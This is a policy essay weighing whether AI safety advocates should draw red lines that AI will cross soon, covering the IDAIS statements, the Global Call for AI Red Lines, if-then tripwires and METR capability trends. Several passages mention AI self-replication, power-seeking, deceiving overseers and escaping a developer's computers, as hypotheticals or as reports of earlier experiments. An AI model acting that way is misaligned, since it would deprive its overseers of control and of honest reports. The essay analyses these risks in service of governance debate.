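# Whether AI safety advocates should draw red lines they expect to be crossed soon

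## What an AI red line is, and what makes one low or high

An AI red line is a publicly stated limit that nobody should cross on what AI systems may do or be able to do, or on what their developers may do. Typical proposals would prohibit AI systems that copy themselves without permission, or that can coach an amateur through building a biological weapon. Most people who propose red lines are researchers, campaigners and nonprofit staff. They can publish a line and gather signatures for it, but they usually cannot make a company or government obey it.

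That weakness became awkward in 2026. A coalition had asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of the year, and in February the AI policy researcher David Manheim asked which lines would be left to enforce by then, since systems already on the market seemed to have passed most of the usual candidates. Advocates therefore have to decide where to put the next line. AI systems will reach a low line soon, perhaps with no visible result, but they may reach a high one too late for the warning to help. Some of the disagreement over that choice arises because people mean different things by "red line", "low" and "high".

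### Who draws the lines

Karl von Wendt's blog post *Where are the red lines for AI?* (2022) is an early attempt to work out what a global law against "dangerous AI" would forbid. Von Wendt had no finished answer, but listed properties that might matter, such as how many domains a system can handle and how opaque its workings are, and expected grey areas more than a sharp boundary. Von Wendt was firm, however, that the line must lie somewhere below human-level ability across most domains, because a system that was superhuman only at strategy and persuasion might already manipulate people into a nuclear war.

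Two years later a group of scientists put actual lines on paper. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, convened in Beijing in March 2024. The result was IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), under which no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, which covers building new systems of similar or greater ability;
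- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely, or able, to cross any of the other lines.

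The other rules depend on the rule on deception, because nobody can check whether a system that hides its abilities is within its limits. Some of the rules limit what a system is able to do, such as replicate, while others limit what it does, such as take actions to gain undue power. A system will usually be able to do something well before it does it, so a red line on ability is lower and will be reached sooner.

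The signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and to make access to global markets depend on domestic rules that pass an international audit. They put the burden of proof on developers and asked for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* (2024) counted 24 signatories, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. Two others came from the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and ByteDance, though the statement did not bind either company. According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists also presented their lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic.

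The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) is a larger and more political effort. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it in September 2025 as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to have the agreement in operation and robustly enforced by then. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. Some signatories work at companies that the agreement would constrain. Examples are Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer.

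The campaign endorses no particular red line; its organisers give examples and leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. Some examples restrict uses, such as handing nuclear launch decisions to an AI system or using one for mass surveillance. However capable AI becomes, these lines are crossed only if someone decides to cross them. Other examples restrict the systems themselves, and for these it matters how low or high the line is set. They would bar developers from building AI that can replicate or significantly improve itself without authorisation, or AI that people cannot shut down at once if they lose control of it. For enforcement, the organisers suggest a treaty, national regulators with the power to license advanced systems, and an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

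Their road map was more modest than their demand. Under it, 2026 would end with either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement opening them. About five weeks before the deadline, the UN Secretary-General was still urging states to develop a framework within another year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

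### What the phrase can mean

For von Wendt, a red line is a rule for developers that forbids something to every actor. It might cap the computing power in a training run or prescribe the safety tests a model needs. Von Wendt has since explicitly distinguished this from an alarm signal that halts development once someone detects it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, takes a similar but stricter view. Its red lines are non-negotiable prohibitions, and developers must prove in advance that their systems will stay behind them. According to the essay, developers of today's large language models probably cannot prove this. On that reading the line is very low, since current models fail the standard before anyone has seen them misbehave.

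Companies tend to use "red line", or similar terms, for a capability that triggers safeguards. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, defines a capability threshold as a capability at which a model may pose unacceptable risk without added protections. A developer may reach such a threshold, and may even plan to, if the protections are ready. The terms do little to distinguish this kind of threshold from a prohibition. For example, Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* groups "red lines" with "capability thresholds" and "critical capability levels" as related concepts.

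Some people also think of a red line as an alarm, an event so plain that people finally act. They may wonder whether it will take a chemical attack planned with AI to bring regulation, or wait for a warning shot, meaning a harmful or alarming incident, short of catastrophe, that might move people to act. In everyday argument, people rarely separate red lines from such incidents carefully. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, which summarises a workshop of 76 experts in London in December 2025, uses red lines to set thresholds and treats incidents as evidence that a risk has become real.

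Suppose the red line is "No AI system may copy itself to another computer without human approval", and testers find that a new model can copy its own files to an outside server and start running there. If the red line is a rule that requires proof in advance, the developer has already broken it. If it is a trigger, the developer must now add safeguards, such as cutting the model off from outside servers and watching it more closely, and may then sell the model without breaking its promise. If it is an alarm, it will not go off until someone finds a copy running where no one put it.

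An advocate who announces that AI has "crossed the red line on self-replication" can therefore be right that AI has reached the line, but wrong if "red line" means an alarm. Listeners who understand it that way will look for an emergency and not find one. They are seeing a quiet crossing, in which AI systems reach a line, no visible harm follows, and neither developers nor governments change what they do.

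### Tests and tripwires

Developers and government institutes run capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a given task, to find out whether it has reached a red line. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written by Holden Karnofsky for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the logic of these tests using the example of help with weapons. The ideal experiment would give capable people without expertise an AI model, tell them to produce and release a chemical or biological weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can substitute a harmless pathogen that poses similar laboratory problems. This is slow and expensive, so most tests at the time were far easier than the real task. For example, a tester might just ask the model questions about biology. An easy test is informative mainly when the model fails,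 because a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to replace an expert adviser. A model that passes may be dangerous, or may only be good at answering test questions. Results can also be misleading if poor prompting hides an ability or the model has memorised the answers. Once models pass the easy tests, evaluators are in a zone of ambiguity, where they can no longer show that a model is safe but cannot yet show that it is dangerous.

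An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, with a delay if they are not. Capability X is the tripwire. In Karnofsky's example, it is the ability to give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer whose model can do this may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and must store it so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer who cannot meet those conditions should not even keep the model. Because the tests are rough, the promise can include a buffer, so that the safeguards start when the tripwire looks near. Six months after the Beijing meeting, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed a similar buffer of early-warning thresholds short of each red line. A developer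 whose model passed one would face much stricter scrutiny. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) later proposed six capabilities that might deserve such preparation.

A company can make such a promise about its own models, and a regulator can require one. An advocate can name the same capability but cannot decide what happens when a model reaches it.

### A line is not a forecast

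Someone who wants regulation to start at a certain level of AI capability is claiming that the risk there is high enough, or uncertain enough, to justify precautions. They aren't necessarily predicting a disaster at that level, just as a town that sets a speed limit of 50 isn't predicting a crash at 51. If AI systems pass the level and no disaster follows, a prediction of disaster would be wrong, but the claim that precautions were justified may still be correct.

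If-then commitments depend on this separation. Karnofsky points out in his Carnegie Endowment paper that people can adopt one without agreeing on whether the danger is imminent. Someone who expects the capability next year can sign the same text as someone who thinks it will never arrive, and the sceptic will expect the commitment to require little beyond testing. There is also good reason to draw a line well short of the expected danger, since tests miss things and some developers will overstep.

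Campaign documents make it harder to distinguish a forecast of when AI will reach a red line from a prediction of what will happen next. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* opens with the prospect that AI could soon far surpass human abilities, then mentions engineered pandemics and mass unemployment. To explain the 2026 deadline, its organisers cite expert forecasts that AI could become able to replicate and spread on the internet as early as late 2025, with a median of 2027. Those forecasts are only about when systems will reach a line, but a reader could understandably take them, alongside the warnings, as a prediction of catastrophe by a certain date.

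### Low and high

A low red line is one that current AI systems, or those expected within a year or two, are likely to reach. A high red line is close to the point of serious harm, so reaching it would be hard to dismiss. "Low" refers to how soon AI systems will reach the line, and "high" refers to how close the line is to the harm. When AI advances quickly, a line can be both low and high, because it can be a year away and just short of disaster. Lead time is the time between when AI systems reach a line and when the harm it warns of occurs, and a high line leaves little of it.

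The chance that anyone responds is probably greater for higher red lines, because the evidence is harder to dismiss, but it also depends on who is in office and what they would lose by responding. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of the most advanced AI. That same week, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), President Trump told the assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. A better-placed red line would not, by itself, have resolved that disagreement.

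A red line against self-replication is low on the scale of time if the forecasts above are roughly right. Its distance from harm depends on the wording. A model that copies its files to a second machine during a test hurts nobody, while thousands of copies that rent their own servers and evade shutdown would be very close to a loss of control. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* rates this line as easier to define than one against power-seeking, because copying is an identifiable action. That makes a crossing easier to confirm, but a laboratory demonstration still gives the public little to react to.

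The red line on helping novices with weapons of mass destruction comes closest to being both low and high. The Global Call's organisers note that in 2025 leading companies already rated the biological risk of their newest models between medium and high. Once a model crosses this line, a person with the intent, the materials and enough laboratory skill could cause harm without any further advance in AI. Of the four candidates, this one is probably the most likely to prompt a response when crossed, because companies have tied safeguards to the capability in advance and treaties already ban the weapons. But it is hard to know when a model has crossed the line, because the easy tests prove little.

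It is unclear where to draw a red line for automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. According to The Future Society's summary, participants in the London workshop observed that AI had already begun to help improve AI, and that any threshold looks arbitrary because the process is continuous. A modest red line has therefore already been crossed, and it is unknown how soon a demanding one would be. The danger is indirect, in that the research brings on more capable systems faster than anyone can check them, so the lead time is very hard to estimate. A response also looks unlikely, because there may be no particular day on which the line is crossed, and the participants expected governments and companies to invoke national security.

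Superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best humans in most or all domains, is the highest of the four lines. Nobody could dismiss its arrival. But if von Wendt is right that a narrower system could already be catastrophic, the harm might come before AI crosses this line, and the warning would then come too late to act on. Neither the Beijing list nor the Global Call's examples include superintelligence as a separate line. Both forbid unauthorised self-improvement, which AI systems will reach sooner and which is one of the likelier routes to superintelligence.

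## The case for drawing lines that will soon be reached

Advocates who propose a low red line usually know that AI systems may reach it without hurting anyone. They propose it anyway for four main reasons: responding takes time, a clearer sign of danger may never come, developers should have to prove their systems safe before anyone else has to prove them dangerous, and the nearest dangers are most worth preparing for. These reasons do not all support the same line, and only the first gives a numerical threshold.

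### Time to respond

Suppose that some measure of AI capability doubles every *d* months, and that a response takes *L* months, counted from the day AI systems reach the line to the day the safeguards work. In that time the capability doubles *L/d* times, so it grows by a factor of 2^(*L/d*). If the safeguards must be working by the time the capability reaches a dangerous level *D*, the line can be no higher than:

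*D* / 2^(*L/d*)

If the response time is 24 months and the doubling time is seven months, about 3.4 doublings happen before the response is complete, so the line has to sit at about one eleventh of the dangerous level. If the doubling time is four months, there are six doublings, and the line has to sit at one sixty-fourth. When AI systems reach such a line, a critic can truthfully say they are nowhere near dangerous.

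Both doubling times come from work on METR's measure of task length. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put the horizon at around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster from 2024. The faster pace held in later estimates. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a blog post on METR's revised estimates of early 2026, calculated tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, though it predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives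 a doubling time of four months for the plot as it stood before METR's November update. That update, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

An advocate who did this calculation in early 2025 would reasonably have assumed a doubling time of seven months. On that assumption, a line at one eleventh of the dangerous level gives 24 months of warning. If the doubling time turns out to be four months, the same line gives only about 14 months.

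Laws can also take much longer than 24 months. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force 39 months later, in August 2024. Its first duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect a year after that. The table shows where the line would have to go for each of these delays, using a time horizon of 160 hours, or four working weeks, as an illustrative danger level.

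| Response time | Line if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Line if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1/11 (15 hours) | 1/64 (2.5 hours) |
| 39 months (AI Act, proposal to entry into force) | 1/48 (3.4 hours) | 1/860 (11 minutes) |
| 51 months (AI Act, proposal to first duties for general-purpose models) | 1/156 (1 hour) | 1/6,900 (under 2 minutes) |

AI systems have almost certainly passed every line in the table. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes in 2025, and by May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. So for a legislature as slow as the EU's and a danger as close as the one assumed here, the formula puts the line below the capabilities of present systems. The practical advice is then to start now, because no future line would leave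 enough time. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* makes a similar argument without the arithmetic, warning that meaningful human control will become harder to exert in the coming years.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for error in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That matters fairly little here, because at the four-month pace a factor of 2.3 amounts to about five months. The formula is more sensitive to errors in the doubling time, because *d* is in the exponent. With a 24-month response, a 10% error in *d* could move the line from 1/64 to as high as about 1/44 or as low as about 1/102.

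However, multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A line placed at three minutes would give less warning than the formula predicts, because AI systems progress quickly from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones.

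A larger doubt is that the measure may not track danger at all. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report from work inside their own companies, and found the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long. If task lengths double every four months, growth would close a 33-fold gap in only about 20 months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict, and if that continues, a considerably higher line would be enough. METR's update provides similar evidence on tasks that need judgment. Its staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reported. If a catastrophe requires good judgment as well as good code, a line based on software tasks may be lower than necessary.

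The possibility that nobody responds when AI systems reach the line is more damaging than any of these corrections. The months in *L* begin only when someone starts to act. If governments wait for a visible accident, a line at one sixty-fourth of the dangerous level gives them no more time than a line at one half, and the advocate may lose credibility when the warning is ignored. *L* can also change. If a government had already drafted a law and could respond in eight months instead of 24, the line could rise from one sixty-fourth to one quarter of the dangerous level, assuming a doubling every four months.

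### Waiting for a clearer sign

People who prefer a high line usually do so because its crossing will be harder to dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) gives the best-known reason to doubt this. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level ability across most domains.

Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had groups of three students fill in a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. Five of the eight groups neither reacted nor reported it, even once the smoke made them cough. In later versions, a student alone responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10%. Yudkowsky thinks people hold back because they fear looking foolish and because each takes the others' calm as a cue. A fire alarm is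 weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it solves the problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky thinks no event in AI will play that role, because people can always explain a milestone away. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess was easier for a machine than they had thought. Experts do not provide a clear signal either. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before he and his brother flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before overseeing one. The smoke, on this view, is "always going to be arguable" until very near the end. People can act on arguable evidence or, in a passage that MIRI's *October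 2017 Newsletter* (2017) picked out, "not act until it's too late to help much". (MIRI is the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded.)

The essay argues against putting off AI safety research and doesn't propose red lines. Using it to support a low red line requires a further argument: if people would dispute the crossing of a higher line just as much, waiting for one loses time without making the crossing any clearer.

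Waiting to draw red lines might also mean drawing them too late. In *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction from AI?*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and cozyfractal (2024) distinguish extinction from the point of no return, after which AI development can no longer be reversed and catastrophe is only a matter of time. Humanity might pass that point without noticing, and perhaps quite contentedly. They call a warning shot convincing if it would make more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development, and they worry that such a warning shot would come too late. One researcher, asked what would change their mind, said an AI would have to take control of a data centre.

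The post also cites a study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock of people who disagree about AI risk. The sceptics expected to raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if an evaluation group found an AI that could replicate on its own and avoid shutdown. They expected to raise it only to 0.25% after an escalation of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage, according to a paragraph deleted from the post but preserved in the comments. This slightly supports drawing low lines, because they can be based on evaluation findings of this kind. However, the sceptics were guessing at their own future reactions, and 1% is still low, as Segerie and cozyfractal point out.

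People can also draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. Segerie and cozyfractal note that after Chernobyl, people lost trust in nuclear power generally and paid less attention to how the Soviet Union had mishandled the plant. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to make a plague. AI companies might respond that they must now hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. Investigators might also be unable to establish that AI was involved. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that they have never settled where the 1918 flu or COVID-19 began. The company hosting the model might, however, find the terrorist's queries in its records.

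*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* concludes that an event only works as a warning for people who already have an idea of what it would mean. A published red line could give people that idea in advance. This is a good reason to publish lines early, but not to set them low, since an advocate can also publish a high line today.

Some readers of these essays expect clearer signs than their authors do. A commenter on the warning-shot post thought that catching a model plainly subverting security measures to copy itself out of its developer's computers would be enough, since that would show both skill and bad intent. Another suggestion in that discussion was to ask politicians and military officers beforehand which demonstration would persuade them. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay commented that people obey fire alarms because schools drill them from childhood, so with practice they might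 learn to respond to some fairly arbitrary advance in AI. Another admitted to normally ignoring fire alarms because they are such poor evidence of fire.

Yudkowsky's own premise also weakens the case for low red lines. If the evidence of danger remains open to dispute until the end, it is presumably most disputable at the beginning, when AI systems reach the lowest lines. His argument gives people who already see the danger good reason to act now, but it gives much less reason to think that announcing a crossing will persuade anyone else to act.

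### Who has to prove what

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, supports low red lines for reasons that don't depend on a forecast. He was already proposing in 2023 that governments set red lines (Fortune, 2023), and he developed the proposal in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, written with eight other members of one of the Forum's expert councils. They want a line to be clear, so that people can measure whether a system has crossed it, and universal, so that it applies in every country and setting. They also want the prohibited behaviour to be obviously unacceptable, meaning that it does severe harm and society already condemns it.

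Besides familiar examples such as self-replication, the article lists impersonating a human, defaming real people and passing on private information. It does not recommend that regulators adopt all of these, and it says that several fail its own tests. For instance, whether advice on weapons is effective depends on what the user already knows.

Such a line can be low on purpose because compliance must also be hard enough to make developers change how they build AI. Adding a filter to a model's output would not be enough. Developers would have to give high-confidence guarantees before release, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. The best guarantee would be a mathematical proof. Without one, a developer might present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

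The OECD essay conceded that developers of today's large language models probably cannot give such guarantees. Russell sees this as a reason to hold back the technology, not as a sign that the rule is unreasonable. The Verge Today reported that, at a press briefing for the Global Call, he said developers can comply by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe, and drew a comparison with nuclear power.

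Such a rule can apply before AI reaches any threshold, and a crossing without visible consequences doesn't discredit it. If a chatbot defames someone, the defamation is wrong even if no wider disaster follows. Supporters also don't have to believe that disaster is close. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had reservations about the word "soon" in the Global Call, but he explained in *AI red lines* that he signed it because people have tolerated too much. Russell does think the evidence is already alarming. In February 2026, he told a conference in Paris that AI systems' behaviour and test results should prompt policymakers to act, according to The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026).

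The comparison with aviation is weakest on enforcement. An aircraft maker has to prove its plane is safe because a regulator can ground it, but advocates have no such power over AI. The World Economic Forum article lists differing jurisdictions, scarce resources and doubts about whether compliance is technically feasible as obstacles. Without a regulator, a line that every current system fails can also weaken the claim that crossing it is "obviously unacceptable". Millions of people use chatbots that sometimes make false claims about real people, and if they keep using them, it becomes hard to argue that society finds this intolerable.

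Russell's argument seems strongest where a single failure could be irreversible. Courts can award damages for defamation after the fact, but nobody can be sure of recalling an AI system that has spread across the internet. The lack of a guarantee that a system won't replicate itself is therefore a serious reason not to release it, even if most systems would never try. Requiring the same guarantee against every objectionable sentence would effectively ban language models, and advocates who want such a ban would do better to argue for it openly.

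### Preparing for what is near

Holden Karnofsky's 2024 paper on tripwires counts nearness as a merit in itself. Karnofsky was looking for capabilities that could go in the "if" part of an if-then commitment, and set five criteria for a good one:

- There is a plausible account of how an AI model with the capability, if widely released without special safeguards, would add to the risks society already faces.
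- Cutting the risk to a low level could require difficult safeguards. If a cheap fix exists, developers should just apply it.
- Without those safeguards the damage could be enormous. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, a substantial chance of more than $10 billion, or both.
- The description is precise enough to guide the design of limit evals, the hardest tests of the capability that anyone could in principle run.
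- The capability "might emerge relatively soon".

Karnofsky's modest reason for the last one is to keep the list short and free of speculation. Hardly anyone can say what AI with unlimited powers would do, or how to guard against it. So he mostly considers abilities that some human experts already have, and asks what would happen if a developer could copy such an expert and run many copies at once. He also leaves out anything that needs a body or personal relationships. Where one capability would give early warning of several others, he lists only that one. For example, the automation of AI research stands in for AI that could do research in many fields.

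The criterion about difficult safeguards gives a stronger reason. Nobody yet knew how to make a model refuse dangerous requests reliably, and protecting a model from determined thieves can take years of planning. If a capability may arrive soon and its safeguards take a long time to build, work on them has to begin before the capability exists. Karnofsky similarly argues that companies that waited for thorough research before publishing any commitments could wait for years while AI kept advancing.

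This argument is quite different from the lead-time argument, although both favour lines that AI will reach soon. In the lead-time calculation, the response begins when AI systems reach the line, so the line must sit far below the danger. Under an if-then commitment, the developer starts work on safeguards when it makes the promise, and they should be ready when the capability arrives, so the tripwire can sit at the dangerous level itself. A good tripwire must meet all of Karnofsky's criteria, including the one about damage, so nearness alone is not enough. Karnofsky gives the example of AI that is very useful for fraud. Banks would probably notice early cases and improve their defences before losses became catastrophic, so the capability makes a poor tripwire however soon it comes. A laboratory test in which a model copies a file to a second computer would presumably fail for a similar reason.

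A red line can also be too close to give developers time to prepare. If good security takes three years to build and the capability arrives in one, the developer reaches the line unprepared and must either stop or break its promise. Advocates can draft a law or design a test in advance, but most of the preparation is building safeguards, which only the companies can do. Karnofsky's view of the companies' commitments later changed.

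## The case for holding back until a line can stay credible

Some people who are just as worried about AI as the supporters of low red lines think an ignored line does damage, because governments and the public learn from it that nothing happens when AI systems cross a line. They would rather draw fewer lines, or none, until they can draw one that people will respect. Supporters of low red lines mostly see an ignored line as wasted effort at worst.

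### The argument in steps

Their argument has three premises:

1. When AI systems cross a red line quietly, people take the next line less seriously.
2. People have limited attention for warnings about AI, and limited trust in those who give them.
3. Later lines guard against worse harms than earlier ones.

People who favor holding back conclude that advocates should not draw lines that AI systems will cross quietly. The second premise rules out campaigning harder after each crossing as a remedy. Under the third, the loss matters because people who stopped listening after AI systems crossed a line on web browsing may not listen when advocates draw one on chemical weapons.

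An advocate can rarely be sure that nobody will respond to a line, so whether to hold back depends on the odds. Suppose a high line has a 50% chance of prompting an adequate response, but only a 40% chance if a lower line has already been crossed quietly. If the low line has a 5% chance of prompting such a response itself, drawing both lines gives a 43% chance overall (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.40), and the advocate does better to hold back. If the low line's chance is 20%, the total is 52%, and it is worth drawing. The break-even point is about 17%. But if a quiet crossing only cuts the high line's chance from 50% to 48%, the break-even point falls to about 4%, and most low lines would be worth trying. These numbers are invented, but the dispute does depend on how much a quiet crossing weakens the response to later lines.

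The second premise is also less secure than it sounds. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, complains that "doomsday noise" has drowned out calmer predictions, which assumes that warnings compete for a fixed supply of attention. But one worry sometimes seems to make people more receptive to another. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, his announcement drew more than 100 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four similar warnings since 2023, none with nearly as much reach, and suggested that public anger about data centres had prepared the audience. High view counts don't show that people trusted the warning, though, and Lichtenberg adds that such surges can start for fairly arbitrary reasons.

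### Manheim and von Wendt

David Manheim made the credibility argument in the comments on his February 2026 blog post, *Smokey, This is not 'Nam*, which was about lines that AI had already crossed. He said red lines are great "if, and only if, they have force behind them". Without force, he thought, advocates make the breaking of their lines "inevitable and irrelevant". He compared them to officials at a shrinking reservoir who keep moving the "Do Not Drink Below This Line" sign five feet down. He argued that advocates should either get political enforcement or stop drawing lines that won't matter, because every ignored line makes the next one less useful.

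Manheim's worst fear is that the numbness will extend to real disasters. If an AI-enabled chemical attack killed dozens of people, the public might be unsurprised and see it as just another crossed line, even though it should count as far past any reasonable line.

That goes well beyond the first premise. People can easily ignore a laboratory result that hurts nobody, especially if they never heard of the line, but dozens of deaths would make the news whatever advocates had said before. Another commenter thought deaths would probably change things, since safety regulations tend to follow them.

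Governments might also fail to respond for reasons unrelated to earlier red lines. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of COVID-19 on If Anyone Builds It. Even a small chance that a laboratory leak started the pandemic seemed reason enough to ban research that makes viruses deadlier or more contagious, but in August 2025 such research was continuing largely unhindered around the world. *Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that people will reframe or dismiss even a major AI incident because they no longer agree on what is true or which experts to believe. If these explanations are right, Manheim may be correct that the response to an attack would be weak, but not drawing low lines would do little to strengthen it.

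Karl von Wendt, whose 2022 post Manheim had used as an example, replied in the same thread that the failure of red lines so far doesn't prove them useless, just as a murder doesn't prove criminal law unnecessary. He argued that people live together on the basis of rules about what they may not do, from the Ten Commandments to tax law. He added that if AI development has a point of no return, people need to know where it is, and that declaring the task impossible only makes failure certain.

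This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a crossing discredits the line itself, but a weaker one to Manheim. Criminal law survives individual murders because police and courts pursue murderers, and Manheim's complaint is that nobody polices AI red lines.

Von Wendt had once been more hopeful that a line could work without enforcement. In *Where are the red lines for AI?*, he wrote that most people don't let children play with radioactive toys, although few laws mention it, because everyone understands the danger. He suggested that if developers similarly understood which AI systems could destroy the world, most might hold back for a while, since nobody would benefit from destroying it. One reader asked how long it would be before "some idiot" built such a system anyway.

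Von Wendt's other reply was that ignoring or redrawing a line is itself a signal. If a developer crosses a published line, advocates can point to it and argue that voluntary restraint has failed and that governments must step in. That would be harder to argue if they had never drawn the line. Manheim instead expects people to conclude from the crossing that nobody can or will do anything. Which lesson people draw may depend largely on whether advocates have a specific demand ready when the crossing happens, and on whether anyone with power is listening.

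By the end of the exchange, von Wendt agreed with Manheim that red lines are useless if nobody respects them, that enforcement matters most, and that drawing too many ignored lines makes people numb. They still disagreed about what to do while enforcement is missing. Manheim would stop drawing lines that have no path to enforcement, but von Wendt thinks stopping solves nothing.

Von Wendt and Manheim were also partly discussing different things. Von Wendt's red line is a rule, which can still be a good one after people quietly break it. The chemical attack Manheim describes is meant to serve as an alarm, and it can't do that once people have learned to ignore it.

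A third participant in the thread argued that advocates should call recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better versions of itself, an unacceptable risk to human control, rather than say that it *will* lead to a loss of control. This wording protects advocates from looking like failed forecasters, but it doesn't make the line harder to ignore. The same commenter warned that complicated regulations can act as "concern-stoppers" when they leave out the gravest risks, so a weak line can do harm by reassuring people.

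### The Lemoine effect

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a related problem, which they name after the Google engineer Blake Lemoine. In June 2022 Lemoine told The Washington Post that LaMDA, a chatbot Google was testing internally, was sentient, and compared it to a young child who happened to know physics. Google put him on leave and said that ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and that there was plenty of evidence against them (Prater 2022, *Google’s AI chatbot*). In July Google fired him and called his claims "wholly unfounded" (Cabral 2022, *Google fires software engineer Blake Lemoine*).

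*The Lemoine Effect*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes what happens when the most easily alarmed person raises the alarm about an AI danger too early. Others correctly dismiss the alarm, and society learns not to take the issue seriously. Nobody can then easily raise it again when the technology has improved.

Yudkowsky and Soares guess that LaMDA was not conscious, so they don't blame the people who dismissed Lemoine. Science fiction had long treated a machine's claim to have feelings as a bright red line, they argue, but the first machines to make the claim had been trained to mimic humans, so the claim was weak evidence. Companies responded by instructing their chatbots to treat the question as open. Yudkowsky and Soares see the same pattern in AI systems that deceive people or try to escape. The first attempts were clumsy and mostly took place in contrived experiments, and researchers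 became used to them. They expect that a slightly better attempt will not be news, and that by the time one succeeds it will be too late.

The first part is close to a statistical truth. If many people watch the same technology and each has a different threshold for alarm, the person with the lowest threshold will speak first, and the more people watch, the earlier that is likely to be. This weakens the effect as an argument for restraint, because careful advocates can't stop the most easily alarmed person from speaking by staying silent themselves. They might still protect their own reputations, provided the public distinguishes them from a lone engineer.

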